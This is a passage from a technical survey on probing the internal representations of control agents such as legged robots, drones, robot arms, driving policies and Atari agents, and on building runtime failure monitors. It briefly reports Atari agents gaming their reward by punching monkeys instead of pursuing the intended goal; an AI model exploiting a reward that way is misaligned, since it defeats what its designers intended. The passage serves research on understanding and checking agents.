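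A neuron can score highly for an unrelated concept by chance if the neuron is active, and the concept true, in most states. If each holds in 90% of states, both hold in 81% and at least one holds in 99%, so the score is 0.81/0.99, or 0.82. One blackjack neuron scored 0.89 for "the total is not 9, 10 or 11", which is true of most hands. The search also makes high chance scores more likely because it tries many combinations and keeps the best. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how high chance scores can get, but Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison.

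They checked the names by changing the input in a few states. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, the neuron for high totals switched off and the agent drew a card instead of stopping. But the new total also changed the input to every other neuron, and any reasonable player would draw on 14 in that hand. To show that this neuron matters, they would have to switch it off while leaving the total at 20.

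Earlier work also suggests caution about single neurons. *How Do You Act?* (2020) found that individual neurons in successful control agents correlated only weakly with the agents' actions, while the joint pattern across neurons was important for solving the task. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) sets a stricter standard for naming a neuron, looking for neurons that can steer the agent and change a physical quantity, such as how fast the agent turns.

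#### Equations

The most exact comparison is with the true equations of motion. Schmidt and colleagues built a version of their model whose dynamics are a short sum of simple terms, so researchers can read the learned equations directly. They tested it on 71 simulated chaotic systems, hiding the true variables behind a nonlinear transformation. For one system, they translated the learned equations into the true coordinates and compared them with the real ones.

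They chose that system from the ten with the most accurate predictions because its equations varied least between training runs, so it shows the method at its best. The translation also required the true states. Engineers working with equipment whose equations are unknown would have neither those states nor the equations for the comparison.

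## Robots and cars: probing for what the sensors do not measure

A few camera frames show everything that matters about a cart-pole. Robots and cars also depend on things that no sensor measures, such as how slippery the floor is, how heavy an object is, or where the car ahead will be in three seconds. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, point out that cameras and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) can't reliably measure friction or how much the ground gives way, and that snow, water and plants hide the ground.

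Concept probing is more informative for hidden variables such as friction, because the network can't copy them from an input. It has to infer friction from what has already happened, such as a foot sliding when it pushed hard.

As with the heat stored in a building's walls, the right baseline is the same probe fitted to the same history of raw inputs, including the agent's own commands. For the robot in Lee and colleagues' study, which used 60 readings at each of 100 time steps, a linear probe on this history would have 6,000 inputs, so it would need a regularization penalty and data from many separate episodes.

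### Walking without seeing

Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground using only its joint sensors and a motion sensor in its body. They first trained a teacher policy in simulation, which also received the shape of the terrain, the contact forces, the friction and any outside force on the robot. A student policy without this information then learned to imitate the teacher from two seconds of sensor history.

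To see what the student had inferred, Lee and colleagues froze it and trained a decoder, in effect a probe, to reconstruct the hidden quantities from one of the student's middle layers. The decoder also estimated its own uncertainty. When the robot's front left foot hit a step, the decoded height of the ground ahead rose and became more uncertain. As the robot climbed, the decoded height adapted to the shape of the step. The uncertainty stayed high afterwards, which they interpret as anticipation of more rough ground.

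The robot's movements fit this account. On flat ground the front left foot rose at most 12.9 cm, but after hitting the step it rose 22.5 cm. Controllers with a shorter memory handled only lower steps, and they failed especially often when the hind legs reached a step that the front legs had already touched. Memory length made little difference on smooth slopes, where there is less to remember.

Lee and colleagues consider the reconstructions a strong sign that the policy builds a representation of its surroundings and uses it to make decisions. The decoder gives partial evidence that the representation exists, but none that the policy uses it. The researchers show snapshots of the decoder's output instead of scores, and report no decoder fitted to the raw sensor history for comparison. Besides copying the teacher's actions, the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's internal summary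 of the hidden quantities, which made those quantities more likely to be decodable.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report scores for a similar case in *SleepWalking*. They trained a recurrent network to control a humanoid robot climbing stairs without cameras. During training, an extra branch of the network predicted the body's velocity, noise-free sensor readings and the height of the ground at 54 points, all one step ahead. The finished controller doesn't use this branch.

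They then fitted ridge probes, which are linear probes with a penalty on the squares of the weights, to three successive layers. They tested the probes in environments that they had not used for fitting. These are the r² values for the last layer before the motor commands:

| Quantity | Measured by a sensor? | r² for the true value | r² for the network's own reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the body | No | 0.76 | 0.88 |
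| Rotation speed of the body | Yes | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint velocities | Yes | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Ground heights | No | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope of the ground | No | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The body's velocity was easier to decode than two quantities that the robot measures directly, so the last layer does more than pass on sensor readings. But the controller also receives a velocity command, and a robot that follows it moves at roughly that velocity, so a probe could get part of its score from the command alone. Similarly, the robot senses its body's tilt, which gives some information about the slope it is standing on. A probe on the raw history would show how much these inputs explain, but Pan and colleagues don't report one.

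The last column shows how well a probe predicts the output of the training branch. For ground heights, the gap between 0.92 and 0.54 means that the last layer preserves the network's estimate well, but the estimate matches the real ground only roughly. An engineer investigating a stumble would therefore first check how the network forms the estimate, rather than whether later layers lose it.

These scores can't show that an agent learns such things from reward alone, because the reconstruction objective also trained the network to make them decodable. Pan and colleagues therefore expected high scores in the first of the three layers. They place more weight on the two later layers, which the objective did not train directly, although those layers still depend on the first layer's output. They also trained a version without reconstruction, and it climbed less well. Probing that version would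 show how much terrain information the network keeps when trained on reward alone.

How the estimate changes over time is more revealing than the overall scores. In one simulated climb, the foot's first collision with a stair raised the reconstructed slope to 0.175 radians (10 degrees), while the true slope was about 0.3 radians (17 degrees). After 0.42 seconds and several more contacts, the estimate rose above 0.5 radians. It approached the true value after about a second, when the left foot had found support on the first stair.

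An engineer would expect this delay, since a robot that can't see has no evidence of stairs before it touches them, and one collision doesn't reveal their shape. The delay is also a check on the procedure. A probe that detected stairs well before first contact would probably be picking up something else, such as elapsed time in episodes where the stairs always start at the same distance.

### Size, mass and thrust

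Some hidden quantities, such as a cube's size and mass, stay the same for a whole episode. The robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* trained in simulations with cubes of different sizes and masses, with no objective to reconstruct either quantity. Probes on its memory predicted size well but mass poorly.

The OpenAI researchers suggest that mass matters less than size for turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. Another policy, which only had to turn a plain block to a given orientation, stored more information about mass. It tossed the block around, so using the right amount of force mattered more. This explanation matches what an engineer would expect, although the researchers offered it after seeing the results.

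They also fitted a probe that sorted cube size into eight equal ranges. Guessing among eight ranges leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. Within five seconds the uncertainty had fallen by about 0.9 bits, and it levelled off at around 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four ranges. The researchers conclude that the policy stores only as much as it needs, but the sensors may not reveal the size any more precisely. A powerful model fitted to the raw history could distinguish these explanations.

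For the block policy, probe accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% across four versions trained on increasingly varied simulations. This fits the idea that an agent learns to identify its environment when environments differ. However, the versions with more variety also trained for longer (the first three ranged from less than a day to about two weeks), so the effect of variety is hard to isolate.

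There is some evidence that the policy uses its memory. In simulation, the researchers erased the memory after the tenth flip of the cube. The next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. Changing the physical parameters instead also slowed the policy, and caused more failures. But the erasure removed everything in the memory, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy uses its estimate of the cube's size in particular.

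A drone's ratio of maximum thrust to weight is a clearer example of a hidden property that the controller needs. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a network with only 2,084 parameters to fly many kinds of quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The network learned by imitating 1,000 teacher policies, each trained for one simulated drone. It was not trained to estimate a drone's properties, but a linear probe on its memory predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio with an r² of 0.949. The network also flew ten real quadrotors that weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kg.

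This is strong evidence that the memory contains the ratio, but the ratio may be easy to work out from the raw history. A hovering drone's thrust equals its weight. If thrust is proportional to the motor command, then

command as a share of the maximum = 1 / (thrust-to-weight ratio)

A drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2 hovers at half power, and one with a ratio of 4 hovers at a quarter. The ratio can therefore be worked out from the average motor command during a hover, at least for motors with the same response. A fair baseline would predict the ratio from recent commands and accelerations. If it also scored about 0.95, the probe would show that the agent's memory keeps track of recent commands, which is less impressive than keeping a separate estimate of the ratio.

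### A robot arm that sees one image at a time

OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement for a robot arm. It was trained to imitate nearly a million recorded demonstrations, so its results show what a model can learn from imitation rather than from reward. It doesn't receive earlier images, so it can't infer an object's weight or friction from how the object has moved. Researchers have instead probed it for facts about the scene and for future changes.

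In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts of the kind a robotics engineer would write, such as "the bowl is on the plate" and "the robot is holding the bowl". They fitted linear probes to all 33 sets of activations recorded from the model's language network while the model moved bowls in simulation. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but they found no such order.

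Most of these facts are visible in the image, so decoding them requires less inference than decoding the terrain under a robot that can't see. The accuracy is also hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues removed labels that were almost always true or almost always false but did not balance the rest, so a probe could score well on some of them by always giving the more common answer. The written instruction also includes the target bowl's location, for example "between the plate and the ramekin", and the other objects start in the same places every time, so a probe could learn some of the initial layout from the text alone.

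In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model represents what will happen next. OpenVLA converts each image into embeddings, which the researchers averaged into one list of numbers per image. They tested whether probes could predict how this list would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They used 400 episodes from four groups of simulated tasks and probed four layers.

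The best probes had an r² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead, depending on the group of tasks, and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty. It may seem surprising that the distant future is easier to predict. Molinari and colleagues explain that changes over one step are mostly noise. There is also a purely statistical reason, because the change is the future value minus the present one, and the probe already has information about the present one. If both values have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, a linear probe that knows only the present value reaches

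r² = (1 − ρ) / 2

A probe can explain part of the change between two images without any information about the future, by predicting that an unusual value will return to the average. This explains 1% of the variance in the change between neighbouring images, which have a correlation of 0.98, and 50% between images so far apart that they are unrelated.

To address this problem, Molinari and colleagues also fitted baseline probes to the present embeddings alone. Probes with access to the activations did better for every group of tasks and every horizon, though the margin was sometimes within the statistical uncertainty. All 123 positive-scoring probes that the researchers tested also beat probes fitted to shuffled labels. Linear probes scored higher than small neural networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, and the neural networks were never significantly better. However, the neural networks may have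 had too little data, with only 400 episodes.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an implicit world model. A simpler explanation is that its activations encode the movement it is about to make. If the arm is about to move left, the next images will show it further left, and a probe can predict this from the encoded movement without the model representing any physics. The embeddings lack this information because they come before the model has chosen an action. Adding the chosen action to the baseline would test this explanation, at least for the shorter horizons. An even more informative test would use cases where the same movement has different results, such as pushing a cup that is either free to slide or blocked by a wall.

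### What driving policies predict about other cars

In traffic, most of the important objects are visible, but their future positions are not. A good driver watches where other vehicles are heading and reacts before they get there. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving policies do the same.

The researchers studied three networks trained on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. One policy learned by imitating the recorded drivers and another by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third network, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once and also learned by imitation. They left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because of the simulator's limitations.

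With the most training data, the reinforcement-learning policy reached its destination in 99% of new scenes and hit another vehicle in about 2%. The imitation policy reached its destination in only 59% and hit another vehicle in 7%.

#### Weak predictions of other vehicles

For each policy, Jeon and colleagues divided the area within 50 metres of the car in each direction into an 8 × 8 grid. Linear probes had to predict which of the 64 cells a vehicle would occupy 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds later. The researchers fitted some probes to the activations and others to the raw inputs. The table shows how much higher the F1 score, averaged over the cells, was with the activations:

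| Policy and training scenes | Whose position | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 80,000 | Other vehicles | 0.061 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 | Other vehicles | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | Other vehicles | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.006 | −0.008 |
| Imitation, 80,000 | The policy's own car | 0.170 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.180 |
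| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | The policy's own car | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.339 | 0.277 |

The activations of both policies added much more information about the car's own future positions than about those of other vehicles. For the imitation policy, the F1 score for other vehicles was below 0.10 even with the activations, compared with more than 0.50 for its own car. The average gives rarely occupied cells as much weight as common ones, so the low score means that the probe failed in most cells, not that it was wrong nine times out of ten.

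The two rows for reinforcement learning and other vehicles show why driving scores can't replace probing. As the number of training scenes rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the policy's collision rate fell from 6% to about 2%, but the gain in predicting other vehicles four seconds ahead disappeared. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy increasingly focuses on the near future and discards information about later times. It also receives only one time step of input, so it has no earlier observations to show whether another car has been slowing down or starting to turn.

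More training data somewhat helped the policies separate important vehicles from unimportant ones. The probes' advantage over the raw-input baseline became concentrated on vehicles that would be close to the car one second later. But unlike a driver, the policies did not clearly favour nearby vehicles that were approaching over those that were moving away.

#### The last second before a collision

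Jeon and colleagues then looked at episodes that ended in a collision with another vehicle. They measured how far the probe's output for each grid cell departed from its usual level 40, 30, 20 and 10 steps before impact (4, 3, 2 and 1 seconds). For the imitation policy, the departures were weak and scattered until the last ten steps, when they became concentrated near the car. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but there were far fewer collisions to measure.

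A warning one second ahead is often too late. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 15 metres in that time, but needs about 16 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, even if braking starts instantly.

The researchers conclude that the policies fail to emphasise the relevant vehicle early enough. This may well explain the collisions, but the analysis covers only episodes where the policy failed. The policies might recognise most dangers in time and collide in the few cases where they don't. To check, researchers would have to compare these episodes with similar ones in which the policy braked or swerved successfully. They could also track the raw-input probe over the same seconds. If its signal rose before the policy probe's, the inputs contained a warning that the policy didn't represent. If the two signals rose together, the other vehicle may have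 swerved without warning.

#### Driving on an empty road

The researchers also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. When a policy's car was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its destination, even though any driver would expect an empty road to be easier. The effect shrank with more training data.

Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the training scenes, which nearly always contain several vehicles. The policies may use other cars as a clue to where the road goes, which works in traffic but not on an empty street. Alternatively, they may respond badly to any unfamiliar scene. Comparing the effect of removing only vehicles that reveal the road's direction with that of removing the same number of parked cars would help separate these explanations. In either case, the test shows that the policies depend on other vehicles in a way that doesn't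 match a driver's reasons for paying attention to them.

#### Changing a predicted position

Jeon and colleagues tested whether predictions about other vehicles affect a policy's own plan by editing the activations, as in the Sokoban experiments. They added the probe weights for a new future position to another vehicle's activations in an early layer. They then used a separate probe on a later layer to read out the planned path of the policy's own car.

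In most cases, they moved the other vehicle's predicted position so that the policy's own plan ought to change, for example by placing it in the car's path. In the rest, they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved. These are the numbers of cases in which the plan changed as intended:

| Network | New position for the other vehicle | Wrong prediction corrected | Total |
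|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

The totals combine manoeuvres with different results. The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15, even when the researchers moved the predicted position of the car in front further ahead. The reinforcement-learning policy sped up in 11 of 16 cases. A driver would expect both responses, but the imitation policy seems to use predictions about other vehicles more when it has to avoid something than when the road clears.

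These results are evidence that the predictions influence the plan, but they have three limits. The outcome is a plan decoded by a probe, not a path the car drove. That probe makes many mistakes. The researchers also did not let the edited policies continue driving in the simulator, so nobody knows whether the edits would have prevented any collisions.

The grid is also coarse, with cells 12.5 metres wide, enough for about three lanes. A safe lane change can therefore leave the car in the same cell, but a small shift near the edge of a cell counts as a change of plan. The probe can't distinguish a near miss from a crash if both happen within one cell.

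Jeon and colleagues show examples of edits towards random positions but don't report how often such edits change the plan. In some of the Sokoban experiments, random edits succeeded about a third of the time. Without that rate for driving, it is hard to say how much of the 61–64% comes from the content of the prediction and how much from disturbing the network.

### Comparing the cases with what experts expect

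For hidden variables, experts can often predict when an agent should be able to detect something, as well as whether it should. Comparing the time at which evidence reaches the sensors with the time at which the concept becomes decodable gives a more demanding test than a single score:

| Case | When evidence becomes available | When the concept becomes decodable | Match with expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
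| Humanoid on stairs | At the first contact with a stair | Roughly at first contact, more accurately after about a second | Good, although training encouraged the network to encode the terrain |
| Robot hand and cube size | As the hand handles the cube | Within about five seconds | Good, including the weaker result for mass |
| Car about to hit another vehicle | Often seconds earlier, but not in every case | Mainly in the last second | Poor in the collisions studied |

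The drone's probe score fits engineers' expectation that a controller needs information about how powerful its motors are, but it doesn't measure how quickly the network infers this. The expectation that failed for OpenVLA was a theory about the order of layers in a neural network, so its results don't conflict with what roboticists know about handling objects.

Driving is the only case here with a clear mismatch, and the strongest evidence for it is behavioural. A late probe signal could have several causes, but a policy that drives worse on an empty road is relying on something a competent driver doesn't need. Probing showed that the policies represent their own future paths much better than those of other vehicles, which may explain the behaviour. Engineers could test this by training a policy to predict other vehicles more accurately and checking whether it then brakes earlier in the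 same scenes.

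## Acting on agreement and mismatch

After a probing study, someone has to decide whether to deploy the agent, restrict it, change it or keep watching it. That person often didn't run the probes and has to rely on a written report.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The report should contain:

- a definition of each concept that another engineer could program, with its unit and the range of values in the data;
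- the source of the data, how the engineers split it, and any choices they made after seeing test results;
- scores for every layer they probed, next to the baseline scores;
- separate scores for rare and unfamiliar conditions;
- the results of any tests of use, with the predictions the engineers made beforehand;
- every concept they looked for, including those they didn't find.

Reporting the concepts that probes failed to decode helps readers judge whether the successes could be due to chance. Suppose engineers probe for 40 concepts that the network doesn't represent, and each has a 5% chance of looking decodable by accident. About two will, and a report that mentions only those two will look convincing.

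Choices made after seeing test results can also change a conclusion. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built a monitor that predicts driving failures from a policy's activations. They reported that their monitor and a simpler one caught about the same share of one policy's failures when they chose the alarm thresholds on the test routes, but that the simpler one caught clearly more when they fixed the thresholds in advance.

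### A short report for a crane controller

Suppose engineers have trained a controller in simulation to move loads with an overhead crane. The controller commands the trolley, which runs along a beam, and the hoist, which winds the cable. It receives the trolley's position and speed, the cable's length and the current in the trolley's motor, but no sensor measures how far the load is swinging.

The engineers fit linear probes on 1,600 simulated lifts and test them on 400 others, all with loads of 1 to 8 tonnes, as in training. They also test them on 200 lifts with loads of 8 to 10 tonnes. These are the (invented) r² values for the best layer, which they chose on validation data:

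| Concept | Raw sensor history | Best of 20 untrained networks | Trained agent | Trained agent, 8–10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing angle | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Mass of the load | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Wind force | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The engineers then edit the activations in 500 states from ordinary lifts to encode a larger swing. They predict that the trolley will accelerate further towards the load, which would reduce the swing. The trolley accelerates as predicted in 88% of states, compared with 51% for random edits of the same size. They don't run this test for mass or wind.

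A supplier might want to make four claims on the basis of this report:

- "The controller estimates the swing and responds to it." The report supports this for simulated loads of up to 8 tonnes. The score is far above both baselines, and the edits changed the commands as predicted.
- "The controller adjusts to the mass of the load." The report doesn't support this, because nobody tested whether the encoded mass affects the commands.
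- "The controller is safe in gusts." The report neither supports nor refutes this. The controller may cope with wind by reacting to the swing it causes, so the engineers should run it in simulated gusts and measure how far the load swings.
- "The controller will work on the real crane." The report contains no evidence for this. A temporary angle sensor on a real cable would at least let the engineers check the swing probe.

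### Why no fixed score marks a concept as present

The score for mass falls from 0.74 to 0.10 with heavier loads, which looks like a failure. In fact the estimates become more precise. The typical error is

error = standard deviation of the concept × √(1 − r²)

If the loads are spread evenly between 1 and 8 tonnes, their standard deviation is about 2 tonnes, so an r² of 0.74 means a typical error of 1.0 tonne. Between 8 and 10 tonnes, the standard deviation is 0.58 tonnes, and an r² of 0.10 means an error of 0.55 tonnes. The r² is lower in the second range, even though the error is smaller, because the loads vary less. A reviewer should therefore ask for errors in physical units as well as r².

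Scores also depend on the kind of concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations along which positions with a concept score higher than positions without it. In one layer, this held in 99% of test comparisons for concepts about which pieces are on the board, but in 76% for Stockfish's concepts. The input shows the pieces directly, so a pass mark that is hard to reach for Stockfish's concepts would be very easy to reach for concepts about pieces.

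The choice of probe can matter even more. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, predicted a drone's flight with a world model and used probes to convert the predicted activations into positions. With the same world model, the average position error was 5.56 metres when the probe was a general-purpose neural network and 1.43 metres when the probe included equations of motion.

Tasks differ in how accurate concept predictions need to be. Raman and colleagues trained agents that act on predicted concepts. With 95% accurate predictions, an agent scored 93 out of 100 in the key-and-door task, but the same accuracy was not enough for good performance in Pong or the diabetes simulation. Engineers could set a separate accuracy requirement for each concept by giving a conventional controller increasingly noisy values of that concept and measuring how much error the controller tolerates.

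### Changing the agent

Once engineers have ruled out faults in the probe and the labels, they must decide whether the agent or the experts are wrong. The best guide is how well the agent performs in situations where the concept should matter. If the crane controller lets loads swing more in gusts than a skilled operator does, the engineers should change it. If it controls swing better than any operator, an explicit estimate of the wind may be less important than the experts thought.

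One way to change an agent is to rebuild it as a *concept-bottleneck* agent, which first computes a list of named concepts and then chooses its action from that list alone. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents, called SCoBots, for nine Atari video games. A SCoBot processes each image in three steps:

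1. It lists the objects in the image and their properties, such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from these values. The researchers first train a small neural network for this step and then copy its behaviour into the tree.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent used the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's to decide where to move, and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%.

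Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the SCoBot and an ordinary deep network fell to the level of random play. The ordinary network would have passed most checks before this test. It had scored 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player, and feature attribution had marked the ball and both paddles as important, which looks sensible.

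The researchers corrected the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, and it scored about the same as before in the normal game (17.5 points against 17.2).

Removing a concept doesn't help if the problem is the reward. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but agents got more reward by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. The researchers had to add a reward for moving towards the joey, and they could calculate it from the positions the agent already used.

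#### What a bottleneck costs

Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots do at least as well as deep networks in all nine games. However, expert guidance sometimes lowered scores. In Boxing, the agent scored 97 with all its concepts but 69 with guidance, which included removing concepts that the researchers considered unimportant. The deep network scored 90. The agents also received the objects' positions from the game's memory, an advantage a robot would lack. When the researchers simulated an imperfect detector, a neural-network version of the agents did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo.

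Newer work suggests that the loss in performance depends on the concepts and on how the agent uses them. In *Prism*, a bottleneck caused no measurable loss in a board game, but the agent had learned its own concepts instead of using an expert's list. Raman and colleagues found large losses on the cart-pole when the list was short or the predictions were poor. The score could not exceed 38 out of 100 with only two concepts, or 43 with predictions that were 85% accurate. Three concepts predicted with 95% accuracy allowed a score of 77.

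*ConceptTree* (2026) compared ways of choosing a robot arm's next skill in tasks with many steps. Two existing concept-bottleneck methods did poorly as the tasks became more complex. A decision tree over concepts was more reliable than a general vision-language model without a bottleneck. It also beat a linear rule that used the same concepts, so a good list of concepts is not enough if the decision step is too simple.

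Agents with a concept bottleneck still need probing. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a component trained to predict one concept may also carry other information. If a component named "ball position" also encoded the opponent's paddle, an agent could keep following the paddle after engineers had removed it from the list of concepts. Engineers should therefore probe learned components for concepts they aren't supposed to contain. This is less of a concern when fixed formulas compute the concepts, as they do for the relations in SCoBots.

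### Changing what people know

When an agent is better than the experts, they may be able to learn from a mismatch. Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and strong players don't, and then to teach those concepts to strong players.

They had no labels for unknown concepts, so they used AlphaZero's search instead. For a given position, the search produces a preferred sequence of moves and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the activations that separates them:

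minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. The assumption is that AlphaZero prefers the first sequence because it contains more of some concept, which v represents. If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move, since those positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late.

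This produced many directions, most of them of no use to a player. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to improve its choices more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
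- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from activations recorded on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty filter is only a rough guide to what people know, because players may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

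Four grandmasters then took a three-stage test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
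| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have become more willing to choose strange-looking moves after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped rule out these explanations. The researchers used such a control for the student network but describe none for the grandmasters.

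The players' comments suggest that much of the novelty is in when to apply familiar ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position. Players know this trick, but here it prepared for giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four moves beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero relies less than human players on rules of thumb about material and king safety.

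#### What would count as a discovery in control

AlphaZero's unusual choices are worth studying because it plays well, whereas a weak agent that makes unusual choices may just need more training. But a strong agent's unusual choices aren't always discoveries. The Pong agent outscored a human player, yet its reliance on the opponent's paddle was a shortcut.

Suppose crane operators treat hoisting and swinging as separate problems. The controller, however, lowers the load slightly each time it passes the lowest point of its swing and raises it again near the ends. This takes energy out of the swing, in the same way that a child on a playground swing adds energy by doing the opposite. If probes showed that the controller tracks the phase of the swing and edits to that phase changed its hoist commands, the engineers would know what it was doing. To call it a discovery, they would also need to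 show three things:

- The controller leaves less swing than the best operators do, on a real crane and with unfamiliar loads. Otherwise it may be exploiting an error in the simulator.
- The technique is new to the people who run cranes, and not merely missing from the engineers' list of concepts.
- Operators who learn it improve more on new lifts than operators who spend the same time on ordinary practice. Alternatively, a conventional controller improves when engineers add the rule.

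### Keeping the probe running

If engineers cannot correct an agent's weakness before deployment, or do not know when it will matter, they can run a probe alongside the agent and raise an alarm when its output looks wrong.

#### Progress in a robot's task

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, did this for π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They fitted a linear probe to 300 successful simulated runs to predict the fraction of the task that remains. The label at step t of a T-step run is 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label anything by hand or collect failed runs.

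During operation, the monitor compares the probe's estimate of how much of the task remains with the fraction that would remain in a run of average length. If runs average 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. A probe estimate of 75% would put the robot 35 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. Its AUROC was 0.91, meaning it scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it caught 64% of failures by the end of the run but only 19% by the halfway point. A more complex monitor that was also trained on failed runs caught 77%, but it usually raised the alarm later.

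The same kind of probe explained 83% of the variance in progress for π0.5 and 69% for the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built. Much of the information is therefore available without training on robot actions, but that training made it easier for a probe to read.

Results on a real arm varied widely between tasks. The monitor's AUROC for telling successful moments from failed ones was 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, much worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up very little of the image, and the arm's movements can look normal while beans are spilling. With only 20 runs per task, these scores are imprecise. When the researchers fitted the probe without data from the bean task, the AUROC for that task was 0.84.

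#### Driving failures

Liang and colleagues' driving monitor predicts whether a collision, traffic violation or route departure will occur within two seconds. It applies separate linear probes to the activations for other road users, the car itself and the map. It then combines their outputs, giving the most weight to the highest, so that one dangerous vehicle isn't averaged away among many harmless ones.

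On three driving policies in simulation, the probes' AUROC for individual moments was between 0.83 and 0.87. The best competing monitor, which only checks whether the car's recent plans and commands are consistent, scored between 0.72 and 0.81. But the probes did not always produce better alarms. With thresholds fixed in advance, the consistency monitor caught 60% of failures for one policy, compared with 44% for the probes, and raised fewer false alarms. Engineers should therefore compare a probe with a monitor that uses only the agent's outputs before relying on it.

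On new routes, again with fixed thresholds, the probes caught 69–72% of failures. They gave warning of these about 1.6 seconds ahead on average, earlier than the last-second signals in the driving collisions described above. With the stopping distance given earlier, a car travelling at 54 km/h towards a stationary obstacle would have about half a second to react, enough for an automatic brake but not for most drivers. False alarms covered 2.7–6.4% of safe moments, or roughly two to four seconds per minute of safe driving, so braking hard at every alarm would create new dangers.

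#### Alarms that name the problem

An alarm is more useful if it shows what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break a policy's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They match each feature with a concept from a fixed list and check whether the match holds in new episodes. If a gripper closes too early, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided too soon. If the feature for "about to close" is active but the one for "near the bowl" is not, the monitor reports an early decision.

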